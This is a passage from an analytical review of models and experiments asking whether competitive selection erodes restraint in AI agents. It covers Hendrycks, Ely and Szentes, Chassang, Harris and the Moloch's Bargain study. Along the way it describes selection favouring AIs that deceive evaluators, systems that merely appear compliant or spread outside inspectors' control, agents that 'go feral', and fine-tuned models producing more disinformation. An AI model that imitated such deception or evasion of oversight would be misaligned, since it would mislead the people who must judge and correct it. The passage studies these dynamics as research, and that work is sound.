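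The three conditions hold both in the example where restraint takes 120 periods to fall to a tenth and in the one where it takes 23, so we can infer little about speed from them. Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how intense the selection will be, and expects it to be strong if agents adapt quickly, vary a great deal and work in highly competitive markets. The paper's historical evidence is that AI developers gave up the inspectable rules of programs like the chess computer Deep Blue for neural networks that perform better but that nobody fully understands. Developers did choose performance over a safety property in this case, but neural networks were better by a wide margin, so it doesn't show what a disadvantage of a few percent would do.

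Within weeks, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made the more basic complaint that such an alarming conclusion had no formal model behind it. It proposed that any model should account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, and for their ability to give AIs incentives by contract, as they do with employees. Some people may want a ruthless assistant, but most employers do not look for ruthless staff.

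The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) develop the point about choice in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks. Lewontin's conditions cover both the blind selection that shapes wild animals and the deliberate selection that shapes farm animals and pets. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, often by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in the broad sense but draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection. People decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so domestication is the better comparison. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that escaped this control and copied themselves, or "went feral", would be a grave danger.

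What happens to restrained agents depends mainly on whose wishes guide the breeding. Someone who breeds guard dogs thinks about the customer who will own the dog, and the mail carrier has no say. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Their reply is strong against the idea that market competition will by itself give AI systems a drive to survive and dominate, but much weaker against the claim that operators will pick agents that damage other people's property, because operators can pick such agents while fully controlling what gets copied.

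They also point out that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am, so careless companies can go out of business as well as careful ones. But airline passengers have a direct interest in safety because they are on the plane. Boudry and Friederich attribute such improvements to customers' preferences, regulation and liability, the same forces that would be needed to make restraint profitable for AI operators. They add that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings so poorly.

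Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without them. They are less confident that AI will stay in the breeder category. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or coat color, which don't affect the farmer's control of the animal. Developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

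Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only move pieces on a board. The example shows that greater skill does not by itself make a program seek power. It is weaker evidence about agents with access to bank accounts and company servers, which can do more damage as they become more capable, even while pursuing an ordinary goal.

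Another dispute concerns who the breeders are. Müller and colleagues note that when developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and change it. Even if the developer selected for docility, a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders with different tastes are normal in crop and dog breeding, and that their variety makes it less likely that everyone ends up with the same dangerous type. Even so, trading, marketing and coding agents that differ in every other respect could all have low penalty weights, because none of their breeders pays for damage to strangers. Boudry grants that people may breed AI for harmful purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and objects only to calling this blind evolution. The argument about restraint applies equally to deliberate selection.

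### When buyers cannot see what a machine does

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. The economists Ely and Szentes examine the consequences of this in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), using a model in which profit-seeking firms buy machines that help make more machines.

Each firm runs one machine, which consists of a unit of hardware and the AI software on it. The firm decides how much electricity e to buy, and the machine turns it into f(e) units of output. Software with setting h uses the first h units to make new machines, each with a copy of itself, and turns the rest into goods for people. Production uses up the hardware, so each machine has to make one replacement to keep the economy going. The efficient setting is therefore h = 1, which gives people as many goods as possible when the supply of electricity is fixed and the number of machines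 is right.

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h slightly above 1. They make extra copies of themselves and fewer goods for people. Whether they spread depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can see each machine's setting h, the market can stop self-promoting machines from spreading. Buyers pay the normal price for machines with h up to 1 and nothing for the rest. A firm that owns a self-promoting machine cannot sell the copies, so it has no reason to buy enough electricity for the machine to make more than one copy. The efficient economy is then *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a few newcomers of another type cannot displace the type that is already common. But if every type of machine sold for the same price, firms would be indifferent between making machines and making goods, and the self-promoting machines would spread even though everyone could recognize them.

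If buyers cannot see the setting at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. An efficient machine leaves one descendant, while a self-promoting one leaves more than one. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing.

The realistic case lies in between. Buyers see how many machines a firm produced, but with a random error of up to a in either direction. Efficient machines always give readings between 1 − a and 1 + a, so a reading above 1 + a exposes a self-promoting machine. Suppose buyers are as strict as possible and destroy everything that comes with such a reading. A machine with setting h then leaves, on average,

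h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving descendants, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x.

Suppose the probability density of the error in buyers' readings falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at ±0.1. A machine with the setting h = 1.05 gets caught 12.5% of the time and leaves 1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92 descendants, so its type dies out. A machine with h = 1.01 gets caught only 0.5% of the time and leaves 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005, so its type spreads. More precise readings do not solve the problem, because machines with some setting closer to 1 will still be caught too rarely to stop them from spreading. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can see the setting perfectly, the only stable economy is the one that produces no goods for people.

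The proof depends on the density of the errors being continuous, so that it fades to zero at the ends of the range. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with h = 1.01 would get caught 5% of the time and leave only 0.96 descendants. Strict buyers could then keep out every self-promoting machine. The model also assumes that firms can unplug a machine but cannot repair its software or reinstall a clean version. Real operators routinely do both, so the extreme outcome should not be taken as a forecast.

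The difference between large and small deviations matters for penalty weights too, since customers cannot see those either. An operator that switches the penalty off may cause damage that customers notice. One that lowers the weight a little causes slightly more damage, which customers may blame on bad luck. If customers enforce restraint by reacting to damage, operators are more likely to weaken the penalty gradually than to remove it all at once.

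### Agents that design their successors

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines copy themselves almost exactly, but AI systems that design new AI systems might produce successors that have little in common with them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a branching tree of possible programs, in which each program proposes its successors and people decide how much computing power those successors get. A line of programs' long-run share of computing power depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average growth factor per generation over the whole line of descendants.

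The agent that grows fastest at first can therefore lose out later. Suppose an unrestrained agent multiplies its computing power by 1.10 in the first generation, but its successors multiply theirs by only 1.05. A restrained agent and all its successors multiply theirs by 1.08. The restrained line starts behind, overtakes in the second generation and eventually holds nearly all the computing power. For agents under an impact penalty, however, the opposite outcome seems at least as likely. Building a more capable successor is a large change to the world, so a penalty that counts gains in ability would discourage it unless the operator made an exception for the kind of action that most needs watching.

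Successors may also fail to inherit the penalty. Harris uses the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, which splits the change in a trait into two parts:

change in restrained share = effect of different growth rates + effect of imperfect inheritance

In the earlier example, half the agents are restrained, and they grow by 8% while the others grow by 10%. This difference lowers the restrained share by 0.46 percentage points in one generation. If 1% of the restrained agents' successors also lack the penalty, the share falls by another 0.50 points. This second loss is about as large as the first, and it would continue even if both groups grew at the same rate.

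Harris finds that success need not increase from one generation to the next, but that it does so reliably if success has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Nearly all the computing power then ends up with programs close to the highest success that any of them can reach. If the people who allocate computing power look only at task performance, and restraint lowers it, restrained programs lose out. Rewarding systems that seem careful as well can also favor deception. Harris shows that selection maximizes both capability and skill at deceiving evaluators when both add to a program's success and the two develop independently.

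Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgment, so that agents gain nothing by fooling people. Automated tests can measure whether an agent finished its task, but they miss any damage that nobody thought to list. Tests with this gap would also remove the reward for agents whose impact penalties lead them to avoid such damage. As Harris says, the model is also very simple. It includes no communication between AI systems and no strategic behavior.

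### Copying the winner's strategy

In a more hopeful kind of imitation, an operator copies what its successful rivals do but keeps its own aims. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility as the *strategy-stealing assumption*. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it as the idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can adopt any strategy that gains others influence. The standard illustration is a contest between an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and one whose goal is to fill it with happiness. Both first need resources, so the second can copy the first until it has them and only then make something different.

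A company that gives its profits to charity can use the same logistics software, loans and advertising as one that pays them to its owners, so its charitable purpose does not slow it down. If the same were true of restrained agents, their operators could keep up with any rival.

Agents with an impact penalty can copy only some of their rivals' strategies, because the penalty restricts the means they use and not just the ends they pursue. Suppose a rival's agents discover that more efficient delivery routes save fuel. A restrained agent can copy that, since changing a van's route disturbs very little. But suppose the rival's agents also sign exclusive contracts with every warehouse in a region so that competitors have nowhere to store goods. Each contract is worth 3 units of reward and has an impact of 4, because it increases what the rival can do later. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, a restrained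 agent scores the contract at 3 − 4 = −1 and will not sign it. The agent can't copy this strategy because the strategy works by having a large impact.

The penalty would also count against the restrained agent's attempts to block its rival's deals. The operator could lower λ until it had secured its position, then raise λ again. But the agent would then be unrestrained during the contest, when it had the most to gain from high-impact actions, and the operator would have to give up a profitable setting after winning.

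According to Carlsmith's talk, an alignment tax can arise from the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goal its designers intended, or from the content of that goal. The tax from the goal's content would remain even if researchers completely solved the technical problem. Carlsmith's example is an agent that will not lie, cheat or steal when its competitor will. Even a perfectly designed impact penalty would carry this kind of tax in any contest that rewards large effects. Carlsmith also mentions caution as a possible handicap, since agents that reflect less may move faster even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

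The talk also separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is like an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and would be better off with an agreement they could trust. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases. The second is a competitor that does not want the outcome an agreement would bring, so an agreement cannot help. The extreme example is a "locust", an imaginary agent that values consuming resources as fast as possible and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

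Many ordinary operators might prefer a market in which everyone penalized their agents for side effects. This is most plausible where unrestrained agents harm one another's operators, for instance by corrupting shared databases. Where the harm falls on outsiders, operators as a group gain nothing by agreeing to stop, so the outsiders or a government would have to constrain them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on some kinds of competition, but he finds this frightening because the power to enforce them could bring tyranny or stagnation.

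The effect of a competitive disadvantage also depends on whether the slower party can keep what it already has. A commenter on the talk estimated about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case even locusts could not take much from anyone else. Similarly, a restrained operator with loyal customers may miss most of the market's growth and still keep its existing business.

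Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, and three strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the growth and Moran examples, the unrestrained type is assumed to have the same advantage whatever other types are in the market. If the advantage instead depends on which other types are common, a restrained type can persist in some models even though it loses to its immediate rival.

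## When restraint can survive selection

An operator that always grows two percentage points more slowly than its rivals loses share whether it starts with 1% of the market or 99%. Restraint has better prospects if this disadvantage shrinks or reverses under some conditions, and four models from 2026 describe possible conditions. In two, a restrained agent does better when others like it are common. In the other two, it does better because bad events sometimes hit every copy of an agent at once. None of the models includes an explicit impact penalty, but each has an agent that gives up some of its own success for other people's benefit.

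### Trading only with restrained partners

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, imagines an economy that AI agents run without human control. Half of them farm barley and half farm hops, and brewing beer takes both. In each period, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and they brew only if both agree to trade. Each farmer then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms close every period, and the agents that invested most have the best chance of winning the vacant ones. A new farm inherits the principles of the agent that won it.

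Humans give nothing in return for the beer. If everyone trades with everyone, agents that give away half their beer expand half as fast as agents that keep it all, and the givers soon disappear. They can survive only if agents choose their trading partners. The model assumes that each agent can see a potential partner's type before deciding whether to trade.

Suppose every agent shares with humans and refuses to trade with any agent that doesn't. A selfish newcomer finds no partners and dies out. But a newcomer that shares and trades with everyone does as well as the others, because there are no selfish agents to refuse. Once enough agents are that lenient, selfish ones can trade with them. Adding a rule against trading with lenient agents doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that drops the new rule loses nothing when there are no lenient agents to refuse. Chassang proves that no finite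 series of such rules is evolutionarily stable.

Restraint can survive selection if agents follow a rule that refers to itself. A "norm enforcer" trades only with agents that share and that follow this same rule, so an agent that drops any part of it loses all its partners. This makes a population of norm enforcers evolutionarily stable. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and 20% of the population is selfish. An enforcer finds a willing partner 80% of the time and invests half its beer, so it expands by 0.4 units on average. A selfish agent finds one 20% of the time and invests all its beer, so it expands by 0.2. If 40% of the population is selfish, the figures are 0.3 for enforcers and 0.4 for selfish agents. The two groups grow equally fast when a third of the population is selfish, and above that share the selfish agents grow faster.

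Evolutionary stability only tests whether a population can resist a few newcomers who arrive once. *Stochastic stability* is a stricter test, based on which types make up a finite population most of the time if agents keep switching type at random. Norm enforcers fail it because they need a two-thirds majority to grow faster, while selfish agents need only a third. By Chassang's formulas, in a population of 20, one selfish agent among enforcers leads to a selfish takeover about once in 2,200 attempts, while one enforcer among selfish agents leads to an enforcer takeover about once in 1.2 billion. If switches in both directions are rare and equally common, the population is entirely selfish for all but two millionths of the time.

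However, that long run can take a very long time to arrive. In a population of 100, a lone selfish agent's type takes over less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so established enforcers could outlast any period we care about if agents turned selfish one at a time. The danger is greater if many agents switch together, as they might if one software update weakened the principles of every agent a large provider runs.

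### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Chassang proposes a "pragmatic" enforcer, which shares beer with humans and refuses to trade with selfish agents only when its own type is common enough. While its type is a minority, it keeps all its beer and trades with everyone, so its type grows as fast as the selfish one. It starts refusing selfish partners once its type is a majority, and starts sharing only when that majority is large enough to absorb the loss of beer. Agents that will eventually give away half their beer must wait to share until they make up at least two thirds of the population.

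Under these rules, pragmatic agents always grow at least as fast as selfish ones, whatever the mix. Chassang proves that if switching is also rare and symmetric, the population spends at least half its time made up entirely of pragmatic agents. In a numerical check, Chassang uses agents that start excluding others at 50%, start sharing at 85% and share fully at 95%. With these thresholds and 20 agents, the proportion of time can exceed 99.99%.

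But humans receive nothing while pragmatic agents are in the minority. An operator doing the equivalent would turn on its impact penalty only after most of its competitors had. Until then, its agents would behave just like unrestrained ones, and its promise would be rivals' only evidence that it meant to change.

Chassang also ran the game with language models. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a "constitution" of up to ten written principles, which its trading partner could read. Forty farms changed hands each round, and every farm then revised its constitution based on its results. The table shows averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

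| Starting constitution | Share of beer going to humans | Beer going to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Share half, refuse non-sharers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The ranking fits the theory, and it was the same with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than the simpler enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. The pragmatic enforcers, whose constitution kept some sharing even with selfish partners, gave humans about a quarter more beer.

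Sharing with humans declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, populations that had started with any of the first three sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Populations that had started with the pragmatic constitution shared more at first, but their sharing fell too. Many constitutions still contained a sentence about humans at the end, but revisions had weakened it, attached conditions to it or buried it among notes on which seeds grew best. Refusals to trade lasted longer than sharing did, so enforcement kept burdening the economy after most of its benefit was gone.

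Competition was only one cause of the decline. In each round, the simulation had a 25% chance of rewriting one of each farm's ten slots for principles from scratch. Each rule therefore had a 2.5% chance per round of disappearing, and even without competition only about 8% of lines of descent would have kept their original sharing rule through 100 rounds. All four constitutions faced the same rewriting, so comparing them is more informative than looking at the final level.

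Exclusion is also a defense only against agents that need partners. A company that grew its own barley and hops could ignore every enforcer in the market. Partners must also know whom they are dealing with. As Chassang notes, Anthropic publishes details of the constitution behind its Claude models, but outsiders can't easily check that it governs every decision, and a full check might expose trade secrets. Agents could instead judge partners by their past choices.

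### Repairs as a reward for helping

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a case in which people can help AI systems recover from failures. Copies of one AI system share weights, data centers and suppliers, so a single failure can disable all of them, and someone then has to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have been useful to them, helping people works like insurance. It reduces a system's growth in normal times but makes the system more likely to be restored after a failure.

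The model follows a *lineage*, all the copies that share one policy. In each generation every copy either helps humans, which uses up a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage. People then restore each helpful copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage may also be able to repair itself, and h is its own capacity for repair divided by the human capacity. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, the share of copies that help is

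p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and at most one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the repairs that self-directed copies receive by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

Suppose failures hit 2% of generations and helping uses up 10% of a copy's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the best share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Even in this favorable case, four fifths of the copies do nothing for anyone else. The formula also gives two thresholds:

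- If people target their help with less than about 85.5% accuracy, selection favors no helping at all, even in a lineage that can't repair itself.
- If the lineage's own capacity for repair reaches about 20% of the human capacity, selection favors no helping even with perfect targeting. At 95% accuracy, this limit falls to about 13%.

These figures assume that copies choose independently, so some can help while others don't. But copies of one model may well all act alike, and selection then favors either always helping or never helping. In the same example, it favors always helping only if targeting is at least 99.4% accurate or, with perfect targeting, if self-repair stays below about 0.6% of the human capacity.

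Success can also undermine the arrangement. If the number of copies grows tenfold while the number of people able to repair them stays the same, each copy can expect a tenth of the help. A lineage with h at 3% then moves to 30%, well past the threshold, without any improvement in its technology. Lineages can also invest in their own repair. Once a unit of resources spent on self-repair restores more copies than a unit spent on helping people, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-repair.

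People may stop targeting their help, too. Checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the checking, each person does better by leaving it to others. In the model this happens through differences in human population growth, which would take generations, but people could produce the same result much sooner by deciding to stop checking.

In the paper, the conditions were tested together on 400,000 random combinations of illustrative values, assuming no self-repair. Selection favored some helping in 7.9% of the combinations, and enough helping to keep the human population from shrinking in 2.4%. That 2.4% rose to 36.4% when people also rewarded systems in normal times with an amount worth 20% of a copy's ordinary output. The ranges of values are guesses, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they suggest that regular rewards for good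 behavior sustain more of it than the prospect of rescue after a rare disaster.

### When harsher sanctions backfire

People can also sanction systems that don't help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers a sanction that removes a fraction π of the copies a system would otherwise make, for example by limiting its deployment or computing power. Inspectors decide which systems to sanction, and in the paper's example they are wrong 10% of the time. Four types of system compete. The first ignores the inspectors, and the second complies, which reduces its growth by 10%. The third only appears to comply, which reduces its growth by 15%, and the fourth spreads through channels that inspectors don't control, which reduces its growth by 20%. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of an unsanctioned selfish system's growth.

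| Sanction π | Ignores inspectors | Complies | Looks compliant | Evades control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Genuine compliance grows fastest only when the sanction π is between about 0.123 and 0.556. When the sanction is lower, systems that ignore the inspectors grow faster. When it is higher, good imitations of compliance grow faster, because they are never caught, while inspectors sometimes sanction compliant systems by mistake. At π = 0.9, these wrongful sanctions take 9% of the growth that a compliant system has left after giving up 10% to comply.

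Better inspection fixes this. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the upper limit rises above 1, and no sanction is too harsh. But if an operator gives up less by looking compliant than by complying, no sanction makes compliance the best choice. This seems quite possible for impact penalties. An operator could advertise a high penalty weight but use a measure of impact that ignores most of what its agents disturb. Its agents would then lose almost nothing, and an inspector who checked only the weight would approve them.

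Sanctions also have to continue, because types that selection no longer favors lose ground again once sanctions end. If helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per generation and people don't distinguish between helpful and selfish systems, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 generations. The paper estimates that one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

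### Copies that face the same judgment

Inspectors in that example judge each system separately. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers judgments that apply to every copy of an agent at once. In its model, an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Copies that took the rewarded action each leave the same number of new copies, and the rest leave none.

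A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always does the task, but a lineage whose copies all do the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average. To survive, the lineage needs some copies that do the task and some that don't. If a share f of them does the task and each rewarded copy leaves m new ones, the lineage multiplies by mf in a task generation and by m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Over ten typical generations, eight task and two conduct, it multiplies by m¹⁰ × f⁸ × (1 − f)², which is largest at f = 0.8. The table shows the results for m = 2.

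| Copies that do the task | Chance that a given copy is rewarded | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct at the first conduct generation |

Each increase from 80% towards 100% in the share of copies on the task improves the odds for any one copy but slows the lineage's growth, and at 99% the lineage shrinks.

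This is a real advantage for lineages that contain some well-behaved copies, but it depends on copies being judged together. If each copy were judged separately, a lineage would never lose everything at once, and always doing the task would be best. If the judgment is shared in half of the generations, it is best for 88% of copies to do the task. Judgment is separate when a customer drops one careless agent, and shared when a regulator bans a model everywhere. The advantage of restraint therefore depends on how often shared judgments happen and whether they spare the copies that behaved well, since a ban that removes every copy regardless of conduct does not favor restraint.

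The surviving behavior in the example is also some way from restraint, since four fifths of the copies still break the rule whenever it conflicts with the task. Selection matches behavior to whatever the environment rewards, which Brennan and colleagues stress may differ from what people ought to value. The best share of rule-breaking copies is zero in situations where the environment never rewards breaking the rule and 100% where it always does.

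### Why a fixed weight can be outbid

Brennan and colleagues also compare ways of building the choice into an agent. In the one closest to an impact penalty, the task and the rule have fixed weights. The agent multiplies what is at stake on each side by its weight, and it is more likely to do the task the more the task's product exceeds the rule's. They prove that if the task has any positive weight, the probability of breaking the rule approaches one as the task becomes more valuable, even where people never reward breaking it.

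The best possible weights for an artificial environment with 144 situations, in 60 of which people never approve of breaking the rule, were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. Even with these weights fixed, the agent breaks the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable. When the conduct at stake is worth 2.5, the agent breaks the rule about 4% of the time for a task worth 2, about 29% for a task worth 3, and about 97% for a task worth 5, passing one half at about 3.4.

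An agent with a fixed penalty weight λ has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a job that could overwrite strangers' files, an agent with λ = 0.5 took the careful way because the fast way added 2 units of reward but 2.5 units of penalty. If the job's rewards double, the fast way adds 4 units of reward and the agent overwrites the files, even though doing so harms the strangers no more than before. According to Brennan and colleagues, researchers developed penalties on side effects, among other methods, because a large enough reward can outweigh a finite penalty, but a penalty with a fixed λ still has this problem.

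Sometimes the reward should outweigh the penalty. If the penalty weight λ reflects what the damage costs and the operator compensates the people harmed, a more valuable job may justify more disruption. But this doesn't hold for damage that nobody should be allowed to cause at any price, and competition adds another problem. Rivals compete hardest for the most valuable jobs, which are also the jobs on which a fixed λ restrains the agent least.

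One way around this is to cap the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. If no job can score above 10, then at λ = 0.5 an action that adds more than 20 units of impact is never worth taking. Another way is a flat prohibition, which no reward can outweigh, but the agent can't unlearn it if the rule turns out to be mistaken.

Brennan and colleagues focus on a third option, an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation. It doesn't consider the value of the task, so a more valuable task can't persuade it to break the rule. But its behavior depends on what its surroundings reward. If people have corrected the agent 100 times in some situation, and it then trains in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, it breaks the rule half the time after 100 exposures there. If an evaluator checks one copy at each exposure, a first violation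 becomes more likely than not after 12. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can forget its corrections much faster, after at most seven exposures in one of the paper's examples, however long people had trained it beforehand. If an operator tuned λ in the same way, according to what its customers reward, the weight would reflect the customers' interests and leave out the strangers'.

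### A careful agent that users underrate

The agent closest to one with an impact penalty appears in an allegory, *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), about a village with two genies. The first seeks approval and does whatever will make the villager believe the wish came true, while others bear the harm. The second compares the harm from granting, changing or refusing a wish with the harm from doing nothing, and picks the option it scores as least harmful. Villagers who haven't used the second genie find it slow and evasive.

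Villagers compare notes and sometimes switch to the genie that seems better. As more of them use the careful genie, more people hear how the other one really behaves. The careful genie's advantage is

difference in usefulness + value that users place on the harm it averts − rival's overstatement − its own underrating + correction × share of users who are informed

One of Lewis-Sandy's central cases uses a scale where the approval-seeker's overstatement is 1. The careful genie is slightly less useful (−0.1), users underrate it by 0.3, and they value the averted harm at 1. Full information would correct their impressions by 1.1 in total. The careful genie's advantage is then −0.4 + 1.1 × the informed share, which turns positive when about 36% of users are informed. If the informed share equals the share using the careful genie, 36% is the *critical adoption level*. Users drift back to the approval-seeker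 below that level, and the careful genie very probably takes over above it. Lewis-Sandy's distributions for how readily people become informed give other values, but the pattern is the same.

The result depends heavily on how much value users place on avoiding harm to others. If they place none, the careful genie's advantage in this example is −1.4 + 1.1 × the informed share, which is negative even when everyone is informed. Exposing the rival's exaggerations helps, but the exaggeration that remains and the careful genie's lower usefulness outweigh that benefit. The careful genie can win only if the value users place on avoiding harm exceeds 0.3. The model's answer to the argument about competition therefore depends partly on the assumption that users care about harm to third parties.

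Lewis-Sandy also finds limits on the size of the community. It must have more than 1/(½ − X\*) members, where X\* is the critical adoption level, so at least eight people in this example. There is also an upper limit, because every wish uses up a shared resource that doesn't renew, and a large community may exhaust it before enough people adopt the careful genie. Adoption starts at zero and has to pass 36% by chance, and the odds of that fall exponentially as the community grows. When people's choices are moderately random (0.1 on the same scale), doubling the stock of the resource raises the upper limit by only about one person.

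Size here means the number of people who form independent opinions, so a million users who all read the same reviews may count as only a few. The upper limit applies only when adoption starts from nothing. A government or large company could bypass gradual adoption by moving enough users to careful agents at once.

Once the careful genie has taken over, though, the village may be stuck with its mistakes. Lewis-Sandy imagines that the villagers ask it to value honesty above all. It refuses dishonest wishes but grants greedy ones, which satisfy the people who make them and slowly run down the village's resources. By its own scoring, it is still reducing harm. It can spread while doing harm on balance only if it is much more useful to individuals than its rival, by about 0.8 on the scale above. If it does spread, nobody is left using the alternative, so villagers can no longer make the comparisons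 that led them to switch.

In the model this state is permanent because users only copy one another and the genie never changes. Real developers update their agents, so lock-in would be weaker in practice, but even weaker lock-in is a reason for caution about a common standard for impact penalties. If every operator adopted the same measure of impact and it missed some kind of damage, customers could not compare their agents with any that used a better measure.

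### Visible restraint and targeted rewards

In all four models, benefits that every agent shares don't help restraint survive. If restrained agents keep a public database in good order, unrestrained agents that use it gain just as much, so the difference between the two groups' growth rates stays the same. Restraint survives only if restrained agents receive something that others don't, whether that is a trading partner, a repair or a customer. Whoever provides it must also be able to distinguish restrained agents from unrestrained ones.

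One condition from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* combines both requirements. Suppose restraint costs an operator c, and buyers pay a bonus B to agents they judge to be restrained. If their judgment is right with probability s, a restrained agent expects sB and an unrestrained one (1 − s)B. Restraint pays when the difference covers its cost:

(2s − 1)B > c

Suppose restraint costs 10 and buyers pay a bonus of 15 to agents they judge to be restrained. If buyers judge correctly 80% of the time, restrained agents receive 12 on average and unrestrained agents receive 3. The difference of 9 is less than the cost, so restraint loses. At 90% accuracy, the averages are 13.5 and 1.5, and the difference of 12 is enough for restraint to win. At 50% accuracy, both groups receive the same average, so no bonus is large enough. The reward t, which is compared with the cost c, therefore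 includes only what restrained operators gain beyond what unrestrained operators also collect.

This condition tolerates a fair number of errors because it involves only two types, which buyers can tell apart reasonably often. It protects less against an operator that lowers λ only slightly, because buyers have much more trouble detecting small deviations like those in Ely and Szentes's model.

In these models, rewards come from trading partners, people who repair or use the agents, and an environment that may or may not reward good conduct. A stranger whose files an agent overwrites has no reward to withhold unless they also trade with, repair or use the agents. Their protection depends on whether the people who choose between agents can see the damage and how much they mind it.

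## What agents and users do under competitive pressure

The models of selection assume that operators, users or the agents themselves move towards whatever gets results. Experiments with language models and records of how programmers use coding agents test parts of that assumption. None of them compares agents with and without an impact penalty, but they show when agents and people give up other limits and when they keep them.

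### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or news article. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated each person from a short biography.

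The researchers then trained the models on the results in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* taught a model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning behind it. *Text feedback* did the same and also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. To measure misconduct, the researchers used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new items. It counted a post or campaign statement as disinformation if it contained any figure that was not in the source, and a sales pitch as misrepresentation if it looked like an unfair or deceptive commercial practice.

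In the headline results, 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split when a trained model competed against its untrained version, while the increases in misconduct are relative to low starting rates. Only the social media figures for engagement and disinformation both come from the same model and training method, so the table pairs each gain with the misconduct of the same trained model.

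| Task | Model and training | Gain over an even split | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
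| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

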